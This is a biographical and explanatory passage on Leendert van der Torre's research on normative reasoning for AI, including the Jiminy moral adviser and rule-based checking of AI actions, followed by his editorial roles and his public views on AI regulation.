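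Jiminy, which van der Torre developed with Liao and others in *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), is a moral adviser inside an artificial agent, for cases where the people with a stake in a decision disagree. It is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The agent cannot consult the stakeholders each time it has to act, so each has an "avatar" containing their norms in symbolic form. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes how Jiminy resolves a disagreement in up to three steps. Suppose that a smart home detects that its resident has fallen. The resident's avatar argues for telling nobody, and the manufacturer's argues for calling an ambulance. Jiminy first checks whether the existing arguments settle the matter. It uses abstract argumentation, which considers only which arguments attack which others and accepts those that can be defended against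 every attack. Here the two arguments attack each other, so neither wins. Jiminy then pools the avatars' norms. The law's avatar may hold that privacy gives way when a life is at risk, and the manufacturer's that a fall followed by ten minutes without movement is such a risk. Together these norms produce an argument that neither avatar could make alone, and it defeats the resident's. Only if pooling fails does Jiminy apply a rule about whose view takes precedence in that kind of situation.

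Both designs keep the moral reasoning separate from whatever produces the machine's behaviour. In LogiKEy's intended setting, an AI system proposes an action and a separate reasoner checks it against explicit rules before anything happens. The proposal can come from a neural network or a set of rules, which is an advantage when nobody can work out a neural network's reasons by inspecting it. But the check depends on an accurate description of the situation. If a smart home misclassifies a sleeping resident as unconscious, it will call an ambulance even though its reasoning is valid.

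Someone also has to supply Jiminy with the stakeholders' existing norms and the rule for the last step. The argumentation can make a decision easier to explain, but a stakeholder without an avatar has no say in it. Work on Jiminy continues in the Dialogue Jiminy project, which held its kick-off meeting during the anniversary week in 2025.

### Handbooks, journals and public views

As of October 2025, Van der Torre's profile listed him as deputy head of the *Journal of Logic and Computation*, where he also edits the section on deontic logic and logic for AI. He was an editor of three more journals, on applied logic, argumentation, and AI and law. He has edited five handbooks. The *Handbook of Formal Argumentation*, with Pietro Baroni, Dov Gabbay and Massimiliano Giacomin, came out in 2018, and the second volume of the deontic logic handbook in 2021. He started the NORMAS workshops on normative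 multi-agent systems and has chaired the steering committee of DEON.

His fullest public statement about AI is the FNR interview. It is undated but most likely from 2025, since it mentions the Chinese model DeepSeek and belongs to a series for the fund's 25th anniversary. The fund chose the people in the series from researchers it had supported heavily, and the article is uncritical, so it is a better guide to his views than to how much his work has achieved.

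He divides the problems of a legal system into three: agents have to comply with the law, monitors such as the police have to check that they do, and somebody has to make the law. He says computer scientists have studied compliance and monitoring at length but have paid much less attention to how norms arise and how to test them. He calls this "the most complicated part of the picture", particularly when AI systems work together. His own work partly fits this pattern. He and Boella were publishing on norm creation by 2003, but LogiKEy tests norms that somebody has already written, and Jiminy combines existing ones.

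He expects AI to develop from conversation to reasoning, then to agency, where systems take actions, and finally to collective reasoning, where agents build organisations together. He thought these breakthroughs could come within five to ten years. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some work in large teams, so agency has arrived well ahead of his estimate.

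He also expects a new European AI Act within ten years and would like to contribute to it. The FNR says he was involved in shaping the present one as a EurAI fellow, but does not specify his role. In his account, European law dealt first with privacy, then with manipulation by online platforms, and now with AI itself. He says this last step has been difficult because lawyers and computer scientists view AI very differently.
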